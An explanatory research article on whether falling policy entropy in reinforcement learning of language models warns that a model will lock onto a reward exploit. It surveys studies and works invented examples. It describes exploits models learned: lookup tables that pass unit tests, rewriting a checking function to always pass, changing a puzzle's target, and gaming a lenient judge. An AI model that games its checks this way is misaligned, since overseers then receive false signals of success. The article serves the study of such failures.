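# Does a collapse in policy entropy predict that a model will lock onto a reward exploit, or does it only accompany convergence?

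## What are policy entropy, reward hacking and exploit lock-in?

Policy entropy measures how spread out a language model's choices are as it writes. Reward hacking is when a model earns its training reward without doing the task the reward stands for. Both terms apply to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm makes the better-graded answers more likely. Policy entropy usually falls during this stage, sometimes nearly to zero. It falls both when the model gets better at the task and when the model finds a trick that earns the reward and repeats it on prompt after prompt. If entropy fell before the model adopted such a trick, and seldom fell otherwise, the fall would be a warning that needs no extra measurement, because training software already logs entropy.

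### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different responses. Training depends on this variety because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model has produced.

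In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier grades each response by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the submitted code against tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), the verifier gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and training maximises only the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts and responses.

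Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, is a common way of doing the maximising. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, each training step samples a batch of prompts and generates a group of G responses for each one. The trainer scores every response and then computes its advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the baseline for its prompt:

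Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the G responses to that prompt. The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the others. A clipping rule is meant to stop any single round from moving a probability too far. The original method also penalizes drifting away from a reference model, but Hugging Face's version switches this penalty off by default. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that all the tokens in a response typically share one advantage. A token therefore gets credit for the success of the whole response whether or not it contributed.

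If the verifier accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about +2.47 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.35. If it accepts six, each success gets only +0.54 and each failure −1.62. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation biases training by giving extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A rare success on a hard prompt therefore gets a large advantage, whether it is a real solution or a trick.

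### Token-level entropy and its averages

At a single position, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only three tokens are possible. A flat distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A peaked one (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11 nats. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of options: three in the flat case, about 1.1 in the peaked one. The documentation of the training toolkit swift stresses that this quantity belongs to the distribution at a position and is independent of the token that the software happens to draw there. A very unlikely token can turn up at a low-entropy position.

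Policy entropy is an average of these values over tokens, responses and prompts, and it can be computed in several ways. verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, computes the entropy at each position and averages the results with the same routine it uses for the loss. By default, the routine sums the values over all tokens in the batch and divides by the number of tokens. It can also average within each response and then across responses, or sum within each response and average the sums. As described in PyTorch's *GRPOLoss*, the token mean gives longer sequences more weight, while the per-response mean weights every sample equally.

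The choice matters a lot when looking for exploits, because exploits can be very short. Suppose, with invented figures, that a genuine solution takes 1,000 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.30 nats, and an exploit takes 50 tokens with a mean of 0.05 nats. Suppose also that half of the model's responses then change from genuine solutions to exploits.

| Average | All genuine | Half exploits | What it discards |
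|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.300 | 0.288 | Which response a token came from; short responses barely count |
| Mean of per-response means | 0.300 | 0.175 | Response length |
| Mean of per-response sums | 300 | 151 | Whether the fall comes from sharper distributions or just shorter text |

The default average moves by 4% while half of the output becomes cheating. All three averages also pool the prompts, so a total collapse on three prompts out of 32 looks the same as a mild sharpening on all of them. The logged value also depends on settings. Hugging Face's trainer leaves truncated responses out of the entropy average if the user chooses to mask them, so the curve can move because more responses hit the length limit.

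Strategy entropy measures the model's uncertainty about which kind of response to give, which none of these averages does. It applies the same formula to the probabilities of "correct", "exploit" and "other" instead of to token probabilities. In the invented example, strategy entropy rises from 0 to ln 2 (0.69 nats) while every token-level average falls. Both can happen because the token entropies summed along a response equal, on average, the entropy of the whole response distribution. That total runs into the hundreds of nats, and a choice between two kinds of response can account for at most 0.69 nats of it.

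Entropy collapse is a large, sustained fall in policy entropy that leaves samples for the same prompt nearly alike. It became a concern mostly because it hinders learning, not because of reward hacking. *R^3* (2026) credits Cui and colleagues (2025) with observing that policy entropy collapses early, limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) likewise attributes plateaus and even regressions in performance to a lack of exploration. Hao and colleagues add that once the responses in a group look alike, their advantages no longer distinguish between them and training stalls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical training lessons, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing winning responses concentrates the distribution, the lower entropy reduces exploration, and fewer alternatives remain to reinforce. In one logged run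 of a search agent, entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of policy entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. It also reports that more severe entropy collapse went with worse calibration, meaning a wider gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The task-dependent correlation with performance gives some reason to doubt that entropy would predict a specific failure such as exploit lock-in, but does not rule it out.

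### Proxy rewards, exploits and lock-in

Training optimises something different from what developers want from a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls what developers want the true objective, what training optimises the proxy reward, and the difference between them the proxy gap. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes how hard optimisation affects this gap. Wang and colleagues argue that even automatic checks such as unit tests are narrow proxies, because they reward a checkable outcome and ignore how the model reached it.

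A coding task might ask for a function that works on any input but test it on only four. A lookup table of the four expected outputs passes every test but fails on other inputs. Moya and colleagues cite a similar case from inductive reasoning, where the model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often list the label of each example instead of inferring the rule, and the verifier accepts the list because it checks only the labels.

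A response that earns the proxy reward without doing the task is an exploit, or hack, and the hack rate is the share of sampled responses that are exploits. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" in a stricter sense, for a whole course of training in which probability shifts to outputs that score well on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. The hack rate can rise without this happening. Suppose that at first 36% of all responses are correct and 4% are exploits, so the verifier accepts 40%. Later it accepts 80%, half of them correct and half exploits. The hack rate has risen tenfold, to 40%, but correctness has also risen, from 36% to 40%, so someone tracking only the true objective would think the run was healthy.

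Hack onset is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold, but researchers disagree on the threshold. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, study coding tasks with known loopholes and set it at half of all sampled responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use a far more sensitive rule. They train a small model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as a judge that may accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. Every ten steps, they measure the share of outputs that match a given degenerate pattern and that the judge accepts but a hidden checker marks wrong. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which that share is at least five percentage points above its starting value.

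Exploit lock-in is the state in which exploits dominate the samples and further training on the same reward does not remove them. Under GRPO, a correct response and an exploit that both score 1 in the same group get the same advantage. When all eight responses in a group are exploits, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update from that prompt. Moya and colleagues describe a feedback loop that leads towards this state. The reward's pull towards exploits is proportional to their share of accepted responses, so the pull strengthens as the share grows. They call this a tendency, because a second term, which depends on whether learning to be correct also favours exploits, can be negative and large enough to reverse the growth.

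A model can stay locked into reward hacking while switching from one exploit to another. Lyu and colleagues seeded pairs of degenerate patterns into models before training. In four of those runs, the model first exploited the pattern it produced more often, although the judge accepted the other one more readily. In three of the four, the other pattern broke out 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

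### What "predicts" has to mean

To count as a predictor of exploit lock-in, a fall in policy entropy should occur before lock-in, distinguish it from ordinary convergence, and improve on predictions made from other signals. If it fails these tests, it only accompanies lock-in.

A signal leads if it comes before onset, and the lead time is the number of training steps between them. Whether a signal leads can depend on the hack rate used to define onset. Suppose the hack rate passes 5% at step 100 and 50% at step 160, and entropy falls sharply at step 130. The fall leads by 30 steps if onset is at step 160, as under a rule like Deng and colleagues', but lags by 30 if onset is at step 100, as under one like Lyu and colleagues'. Deng and colleagues also assign runs that never hack an onset at the last step of training. This is reasonable for their purpose, but an analysis of entropy that treated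 these as real onsets would credit every early dip in a clean run with a long lead.

Specificity means that the signal is rarer in clean runs than in hacking runs. This is hard to achieve because entropy generally falls in healthy training too. Suppose 10 of 100 runs end in hacking, and an alarm goes off in nine of those and in half of the 90 clean runs. Then 45 of the 54 alarms are false, and an engineer who stopped training at each alarm would be wrong five times out of six. Measuring specificity requires comparable runs that stay clean, and the experiment has to be designed to include them. Lyu and colleagues ran unseeded controls, in which no pattern took off within 300 steps. In their main runs, all the exploitation occurred on prompts that the starting model found hard, where an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times the advantage it earned on easy prompts.

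Added value means that the signal provides information beyond what reward and the current hack rate already show. A fall in entropy may be real and specific but add nothing if it occurs in the same step as a jump in the hack rate from 2% to 10%, because anyone monitoring the hack rate can already see the jump.

A model with a higher hack rate before training can take much longer to reach onset than one that starts with hardly any hacking, Deng and colleagues found. This leaves room for entropy to improve on the hack rate as a predictor, but other methods can predict onset before training begins. SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, learns from a few small reference runs how sampled outcomes shift the mix of correct, hacking and other responses. Fitted on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it estimated the median onset of eight unseen training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter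 model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each target recipe.

Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs that showed exploitation. This is a strong result, but they had deliberately raised the patterns' frequencies beforehand because the unmodified model almost never produced them.

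Both methods depend on someone recognising the exploit. SimHack needs labelled responses from its reference runs, and Lyu and colleagues audited a fixed list of 14 patterns. Entropy needs no labels, so if it adds anything, it is most likely to do so in a run with an exploit that nobody has written a detector for. The hack rate in such a run is unknown, and the only other curve available is the reward, which rises whether or not the model is exploiting it.

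## Why does entropy fall in healthy training?

Entropy falls in healthy training mainly because, on tasks a pretrained model can partly do, its most likely responses are also its better ones. A verifier that accepts correct answers therefore tends to reward what the model was already likely to write, and each reward concentrates the probability further. Algebraically, this effect doesn't depend on why a response was rewarded. Part of the fall has little to do with learning, because common training settings lower entropy even when rewards are random.

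### From one update to a change in entropy

At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b). Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz. To first order, the probability of token a changes by

Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) · (Δz_a − mean(Δz))

where the mean weights each token by its probability. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The entropy H = −Σ π ln π then changes by −Σ Δπ(a) · (ln π(a) + 1). The "+1" drops out because the probability changes sum to zero, which leaves

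ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz)

with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from π. Entropy falls when the logits of already likely tokens rise the most.

The training algorithm determines Δz. Under plain policy gradient, the expected change in a token's logit is η · π(a) · A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage, here the reward for token a minus the average reward under π. The factor π(a) appears because the model samples a token only as often as its probability allows. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine the two steps into

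ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln π, π·A)

The proof treats the logits in each context as parameters that an update can change independently. Real models share weights across contexts, so for them the formula is an approximation.

If three tokens have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), their entropy is 0.898 nats. If only the most likely token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, and π·A is (0.24, −0.18, −0.06). The covariance of these values with ln π = (−0.511, −1.204, −2.303) is about 0.081, so entropy falls by about 0.081 times the learning rate. The table repeats the calculation with the reward on each of the other tokens.

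| Rewarded token | Advantages | π·A | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest (0.6) | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.24, −0.18, −0.06 | −0.081 η |
| Middle (0.3) | −0.3, 0.7, −0.3 | −0.18, 0.21, −0.03 | +0.057 η |
| Rarest (0.1) | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.06, −0.03, 0.09 | +0.024 η |

Rewarding the rarest token raises entropy less than rewarding the middle one, because the model rarely samples the rarest token, so the expected update is small.

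Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the rewarded token already was, not on whether the reward was deserved. Suppose the verifier keeps rewarding the rarest token until it has a probability of 0.6, with 0.3 and 0.1 left for the other two. The distribution then has the same three probabilities as at the start, assigned to different tokens, and the next update lowers entropy by 0.081 η. A rare behaviour that earns reward should therefore raise entropy while it spreads and lower it once it dominates, whether it is a new proof technique or a lookup table of expected outputs. The same arithmetic applies to kinds of response if entropy is split by strategy.

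Hao and colleagues derive a more precise formula, which puts the line between "likely" and "unlikely" tokens at a probability of exp(−H), or one divided by the effective number of options. The example has about 2.45 effective options, so the line is at 0.41. Rewarding a token above the line lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy. Penalties have the opposite effect, so a model that is only learning to avoid its rare mistakes also loses entropy.

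### Why the likely responses usually get the reward

The formula doesn't require the covariance to be positive, but in practice it nearly always is. Cui and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO without clipping. They treated each whole response as a single action, computed the covariance across the sampled responses for each prompt, and then averaged over the batch. The covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was large early on, when entropy was dropping fast, and settled at a lower level as the drop in entropy slowed.

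They read the large early values as a sign that the starting model is well calibrated, so the responses it finds probable tend to be correct. The covariance was higher on prompts the model mostly solved than on prompts it mostly failed, which fits this reading. On hard prompts, the likely response is often wrong, so rewards line up less well with probability. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion from their own derivation. They add that the effect also occurs in algorithms that use each batch of samples for a single update. Reusing a batch for several updates amplifies the effect.

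The evidence that the covariance formula predicts the size of an entropy change is much weaker. Hao and colleagues compared Cui and colleagues' estimate with the measured change in token-level entropy during ordinary GRPO training of three models, and found Pearson correlations of about 0.00, 0.05 and 0.03. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each position, reached 0.42, 0.39 and 0.42, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.72. They attribute the earlier estimate's poor fit to its assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch.

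Both results can be right. Cui and colleagues compared two curves averaged over whole batches, and two quantities that start high and then settle will look alike on a plot even if one predicts the other poorly for individual tokens. The derivation is good support for the direction of the change, but a poor basis for calculating how far entropy should have fallen and treating any further drop as suspicious.

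A very small share of tokens accounts for much of the change in entropy. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.654 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues designed two interventions based on this. Clip-Cov randomly drops some high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the highest-covariance tokens' probabilities relative to the policy that generated the samples. The two methods affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens. After entropy in the baseline run had levelled off, entropy with KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher.

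*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* separates tokens by the sign of their advantage. Raising the probability of a sampled token lowers the probability of all the others. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, positive advantages concentrate the distribution and negative ones spread it out. The paper tests this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, with 256 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. One run used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, and another used only tokens with advantages of zero or less.

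Entropy was 0.015 in the run trained only on positive advantages and 0.884 in the run trained only on negative ones. Plain GRPO gave 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four, so with four updates its entropy was almost as low as in the positive-only run. Hao and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison and also found that entropy collapsed rapidly with positive samples only and stayed high with negative ones.

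The positive-only and negative-only models were almost equally accurate despite a sixtyfold difference in entropy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with 64 samples per question, the positive-only model was right 42.3% of the time and the negative-only model 42.7%.

### The fitted law between entropy and accuracy

The best-known evidence, however, is that entropy and performance move together. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding tasks. In every run, entropy collapsed early and validation accuracy levelled off at the same time. On average across the models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

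One equation fitted the relationship in all of their runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The law is R = b − a·exp(H), where R is validation accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, accuracy falls linearly as that number rises. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, which are invented values, a model with an entropy of 0.30 nats has 1.35 effective options and an accuracy of 36%. At 0.05 nats it has 1.05 options and an accuracy of 48%. At zero entropy it has one option and reaches its accuracy ceiling on that data, b − a, or 50%. The constant a is the accuracy the model gains for each effective option it gives up.

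The constants changed with the training data but not with the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a and b varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues also fitted the law on the first 36 training steps, about 15% of the run, and used it to forecast the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on coding. These forecasts are stronger evidence for the law than the fit itself, because a curve with two free constants can often fit two quantities that both change steadily and then flatten.

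Cui and colleagues limit their law to training without any intervention on entropy, and they note that studies using other starting models or off-policy data saw different entropy patterns. They also chose verifiable tasks expressly to avoid reward hacking, and R in their equation is accuracy on separate validation problems, so the law describes healthy convergence. In a run that locked onto an exploit, entropy would presumably fall without the validation accuracy the law predicts. But an engineer could only detect this by measuring validation accuracy, which would reveal the problem without the entropy data.

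*Revisiting Entropy* found no such regular relationship. It reports Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and so do not depend on the shape of the curve. If accuracy rose whenever entropy fell, the correlation would be −1. The table shows entropy's correlation with mean accuracy over 64 samples per question and with the share of questions that at least one of the 64 samples answers correctly.

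| Benchmark | Entropy and mean accuracy | Entropy and any-of-64 success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only coding comes near −1, although the model trained only on mathematics. On AIME 2024 the correlation has the opposite sign from the one the law implies. The method may explain part of the disagreement. A rank correlation gives every checkpoint the same weight, so if most checkpoints come from the long plateau, where both quantities barely move, noise there can outweigh the early climb. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions. Still, a law that held tightly for this model seems unlikely to produce 0.42 on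 one benchmark and −0.89 on another. The any-of-64 score is positively correlated with entropy on all five mathematics benchmarks, as expected if more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

Experiments that change entropy deliberately give cleaner evidence. *Revisiting Entropy* measured the model's entropy before training (0.3657) and added a bonus to the training objective whenever entropy dropped below that value. Entropy fell sharply at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the run without the bonus. Average accuracy over the five mathematics benchmarks was nearly the same, at 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% for plain GRPO with four updates per batch.

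Cui and colleagues report larger gains from keeping entropy high. Their KL-Cov method raised average benchmark accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% on a 32-billion-parameter model. But keeping entropy high was not enough by itself. An ordinary entropy bonus with a well-chosen coefficient stabilised entropy without improving performance, and doubling the coefficient made entropy explode. They also found no relationship between the level at which an intervention held entropy and how well the model performed.

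*Revisiting Entropy* compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers before and after training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities. After GRPO, the probabilities of both kinds had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. The effect was strongest with a negative entropy bonus, which speeds up collapse, weaker in plain GRPO, and weakest with positive bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002. Training therefore reduces the calibration that made entropy fall in the first place, and a late-stage model can be nearly certain of a wrong answer to an ordinary mathematics problem even when the run contains no exploit.

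### Entropy can fall when the rewards are random

Training on random rewards can lower entropy, even though such rewards carry no information about which responses are better. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the clipping rule in GRPO and its relatives. GRPO usually makes several updates on the same batch of responses, comparing each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the response. With the usual threshold of 0.2, it stops pushing up a token from an above-average response once the token's probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops pushing down a token from a below-average response once the token's probability has fallen by more than 20%.

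Clipping can lower entropy even when rewards are random. With random rewards, the advantage is unrelated to the token and is positive as often as negative. Without clipping, the expected upward and downward pushes cancel, and to first order entropy does not change. Clipping breaks this balance because it mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.08, while a token at 0.01 only has to reach 0.012. The upper limit blocks upward pushes on rare tokens, which would have raised entropy, and the lower limit blocks downward pushes, which would have lowered it. When both limits are 0.2, the upper one has the larger effect, so entropy falls.

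The argument applies only to distributions in which one token holds nearly all the probability, and trained language models produce such distributions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Park and colleagues found a token with a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Random rewards consistently lowered entropy in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, but when they gave random rewards to a freshly initialised model, whose distributions are close to flat, entropy stayed roughly constant.

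They also tested the mechanism under realistic conditions, with true GRPO advantages and the AdamW optimiser that most training uses. After one shared update, they copied the entire training state four times and made the second update with no clipping, the lower limit only, the upper limit only, or both. Compared with no clipping, the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.54 thousandths of a nat, the upper limit alone lowered it by 1.57, and both together lowered it by 0.94. This bias comes from a single update and recurs over hundreds of them.

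True rewards also lower entropy. With the upper limit off and the lower limit at 0.2, entropy rose under random rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while it still fell under true rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to training that suppresses incorrect lines of reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two runs used different models, but it is consistent with the covariance formula.

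A single setting can determine whether entropy rises or falls. In the *Revisiting Entropy* experiments, raising the upper clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 turned the collapse into an increase, with an entropy of 0.539 against 0.018 for plain GRPO with four updates per batch. Mean accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 44.0% and 45.0%, respectively. Removing clipping altogether gave an entropy of 0.067. Training on a random subset of 5,031 problems led to lower entropy than training on the full 17,000, and with only 616 problems the model still performed about as well. Differences in entropy between runs with different thresholds, batch reuse or datasets therefore reflect much more than what the models learned.

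The number format can also lower entropy. Petrenko and colleagues noticed that common training software rounds each log-probability to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 before calculating the ratio that the clipping rule uses. The rounding errors become proportional errors when the software converts the logarithms back, and the overestimates outweigh the underestimates, so the calculated ratio is too high on average. Tokens therefore reach the upper limit too soon and the lower limit too late, and both errors push entropy down.

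To measure the effect of the rounding, they trained Qwen-3-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose clipping thresholds (0.2 below, 0.28 above) should preserve entropy. The task was AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent completes assignments with software tools and unit tests check the final state. With the usual software, entropy collapsed. After they removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. They suggest that some of the entropy collapse in earlier reports may have been an artefact of this kind.

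### When logged entropy rises

The corrected AppWorld run shows that entropy can rise while a verifier gives all the rewards, in a setting much closer to practical agent work than short mathematics problems. However, a rising line in a training log does not always mean that entropy rose. An entropy bonus enters the loss as −αH, where H is the entropy and α is a small coefficient, and software may record this term instead of H. During collapse, H falls while −αH climbs towards zero. If α is 0.001 and entropy drops from 0.30 to 0.05 nats, the recorded term goes from −0.00030 to −0.00005. Someone who took that term for the entropy itself would conclude that the policy was broadening while it was collapsing, so readers need to know the sign and coefficient of the logged quantity before they can interpret its direction.

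Park and colleagues' clipping result does not settle whether entropy rises or falls under every algorithm. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents based on Qwen 3.5 9B to repair software from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. Its baseline, TMax, gives a reward of 0 or 1 only after the agent has submitted a patch and the tests have run. The training objective replaces GRPO's clipping with a mask, from a method called DPPO, to select which tokens still receive an update. Park and colleagues' derivation does not cover this mask, so the direction of entropy in such runs has to be measured.

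### The path matters more than the end point

Petrenko and colleagues argue that how entropy changes throughout training is more informative than how much remains at the end. They trained Qwen-3 models with several algorithms on AppWorld, with 90 training tasks, and on competition mathematics, with 563 training problems. Policies trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, which uses each batch for a single update, lost considerably less. Runs in which entropy collapsed early, such as GRPO with Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld, ended with much lower test accuracy than runs in which it held steady. When the entropy of two runs diverged only in the last steps, their accuracy hardly differed.

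Two runs can end with the same entropy even if one stopped learning early and the other sharpened its answers at the end. A policy whose responses lose their variety at step 50 of 500 samples near copies of the same response for the remaining 450 steps, whereas a policy that narrows at step 480 has already explored the alternatives.

Petrenko and colleagues support this with a plot of checkpoints in which test accuracy rises with cumulative entropy, the sum of all the entropy in the run up to that checkpoint. Some of that correlation arises because cumulative entropy can only grow during a run, and accuracy usually grows too. The comparisons between whole runs avoid this problem, and their results are clearer on AppWorld than on mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen-3's developers had already optimised it heavily for AIME problems, which would leave less for exploration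 to find.

The harm from an early entropy collapse shows most directly in an experiment where Qwen-3-8B was trained on one of the two tasks and the best checkpoint was then trained on the other. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, in both orders. Models first trained with DAPO, or with REPO, the paper's own method for regulating entropy, began the second stage with ample entropy and kept exploring. The best GRPO checkpoint had done well on its first task, and its accuracy there did not show that it had become less able to learn something else.

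## What happens to entropy when a model settles on an exploit?

Policy entropy can fall, stay level or rise when a model settles on an exploit. The switch from honest answers to exploits itself has little effect on the logged average entropy. The average changes mainly because the exploit's text is more or less varied, or longer or shorter, than the honest answers it replaces. Two exploits of the same reward can therefore move entropy in opposite directions.

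### Strategy and wording

For one prompt, let Y be the model's whole response and S the strategy that the response follows, such as "correct" or "exploit". Every response belongs to exactly one strategy, so the chain rule of entropy splits the uncertainty over responses into two parts:

H(Y) = H(S) + Σ p(s) · H(Y | s)

H(S) is the strategy entropy, and p(s) is the share of responses that follow strategy s. H(Y | s) is the entropy of the responses within that strategy, or how much their wording varies. The logged curve combines strategy entropy and wording entropy, since token entropies sum to H(Y) on average.

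If a model has two strategies and uses the exploit in a fraction p of its responses, its strategy entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.056 nats when 1% of responses are exploits, 0.693 at 50% and 0.135 at 97%. Strategy entropy therefore rises until the exploit accounts for half the samples, then falls, and it would do the same if a correct method spread this way.

These amounts are much smaller than the entropy of the wording. Suppose every response has 500 tokens and honest answers average 0.30 nats per token, or 150 nats each. At its peak, strategy entropy adds 0.693 / 500, or about 0.0014 nats per token. The table shows the mean token entropy for three invented exploits, whose responses average 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45 nats per token.

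| Exploit share | Strategy entropy | Stereotyped exploit (0.05) | Exploit as varied as honest answers (0.30) | More varied exploit (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.298 | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.176 | 0.301 | 0.376 |
| 97% | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.300 | 0.446 |

When the exploit is as varied as an honest answer, average per-token entropy goes from 0.300 to 0.301 and back while the model replaces almost all its honest answers with the exploit. That change is too small to notice on a training plot. Strategy entropy is large enough to see only when responses are very short. Over a five-token answer, 0.693 nats comes to 0.139 per token. In a long response, strategy entropy is concentrated in the few tokens that determine which strategy the response follows, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes it.

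The wording term falls when the exploit is nearly the same text every time, such as a test function rewritten to return True. It stays about level when the exploit is a small edit at the end of an ordinary attempt, since most of the text matches an honest answer. It rises when the verifier accepts many wrong outputs but only a few right ones, because the model can then vary its output more than it could when solving the task.

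Averaging entropy over tokens hides the effect of short exploits and exaggerates the effect of long ones. If 10% of responses are 5,000-token exploits at 0.05 nats per token and the rest are the 500-token honest answers above, the exploits supply 53% of the tokens. The average drops from 0.30 to about 0.17 nats per token, even though 90% of responses are still honest.

The wording of an exploit should also narrow as the reward reinforces it, according to the covariance formula. Under GRPO, this narrowing slows once most responses use the exploit, because most groups stop producing updates. If 97% of responses to every prompt use the exploit, only about 22% of groups of eight contain a response that doesn't. An exploit that takes over quickly may therefore keep much of the variety in wording it had when it took over.

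The chain rule holds for each prompt separately, and pooling prompts can mislead. If a model always uses the exploit on half of its prompts and never on the others, the pooled exploit share is 50% and the pooled strategy entropy is 0.693 nats, but the strategy entropy on each prompt is zero.

### Two exploits of one puzzle

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of one reward with two very different exploits. The model has to combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one Python file with the puzzle and another with the function that checks the answer, and it returns both, so it can edit either. Training rewards any response whose returned test file passes, and adds a small reward for correct formatting. A separate check against the original puzzle, which training never uses, shows whether the model solved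 it.

Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that had cheated in roughly 1.2% of them. After this, several models that had not cheated before began to do so during reinforcement learning. The paper compares one model of each kind under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1, which draws from the model's own probabilities.

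| Model | Training | Exploit | Exploit rate, greedy | Exploit rate, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Rewrites the checking function so that it always passes | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | Changes the target to a number it can reach | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Khalifa and colleagues interpret the 11-point gap in the 7B model as a form of mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on a single stereotyped response. They take the 3B model's steady rate as a sign of a more spread-out distribution. Their interpretation is plausible for the wording of the responses, because the 7B model modified the test file in essentially every exploit, and its edit is the same for any puzzle.

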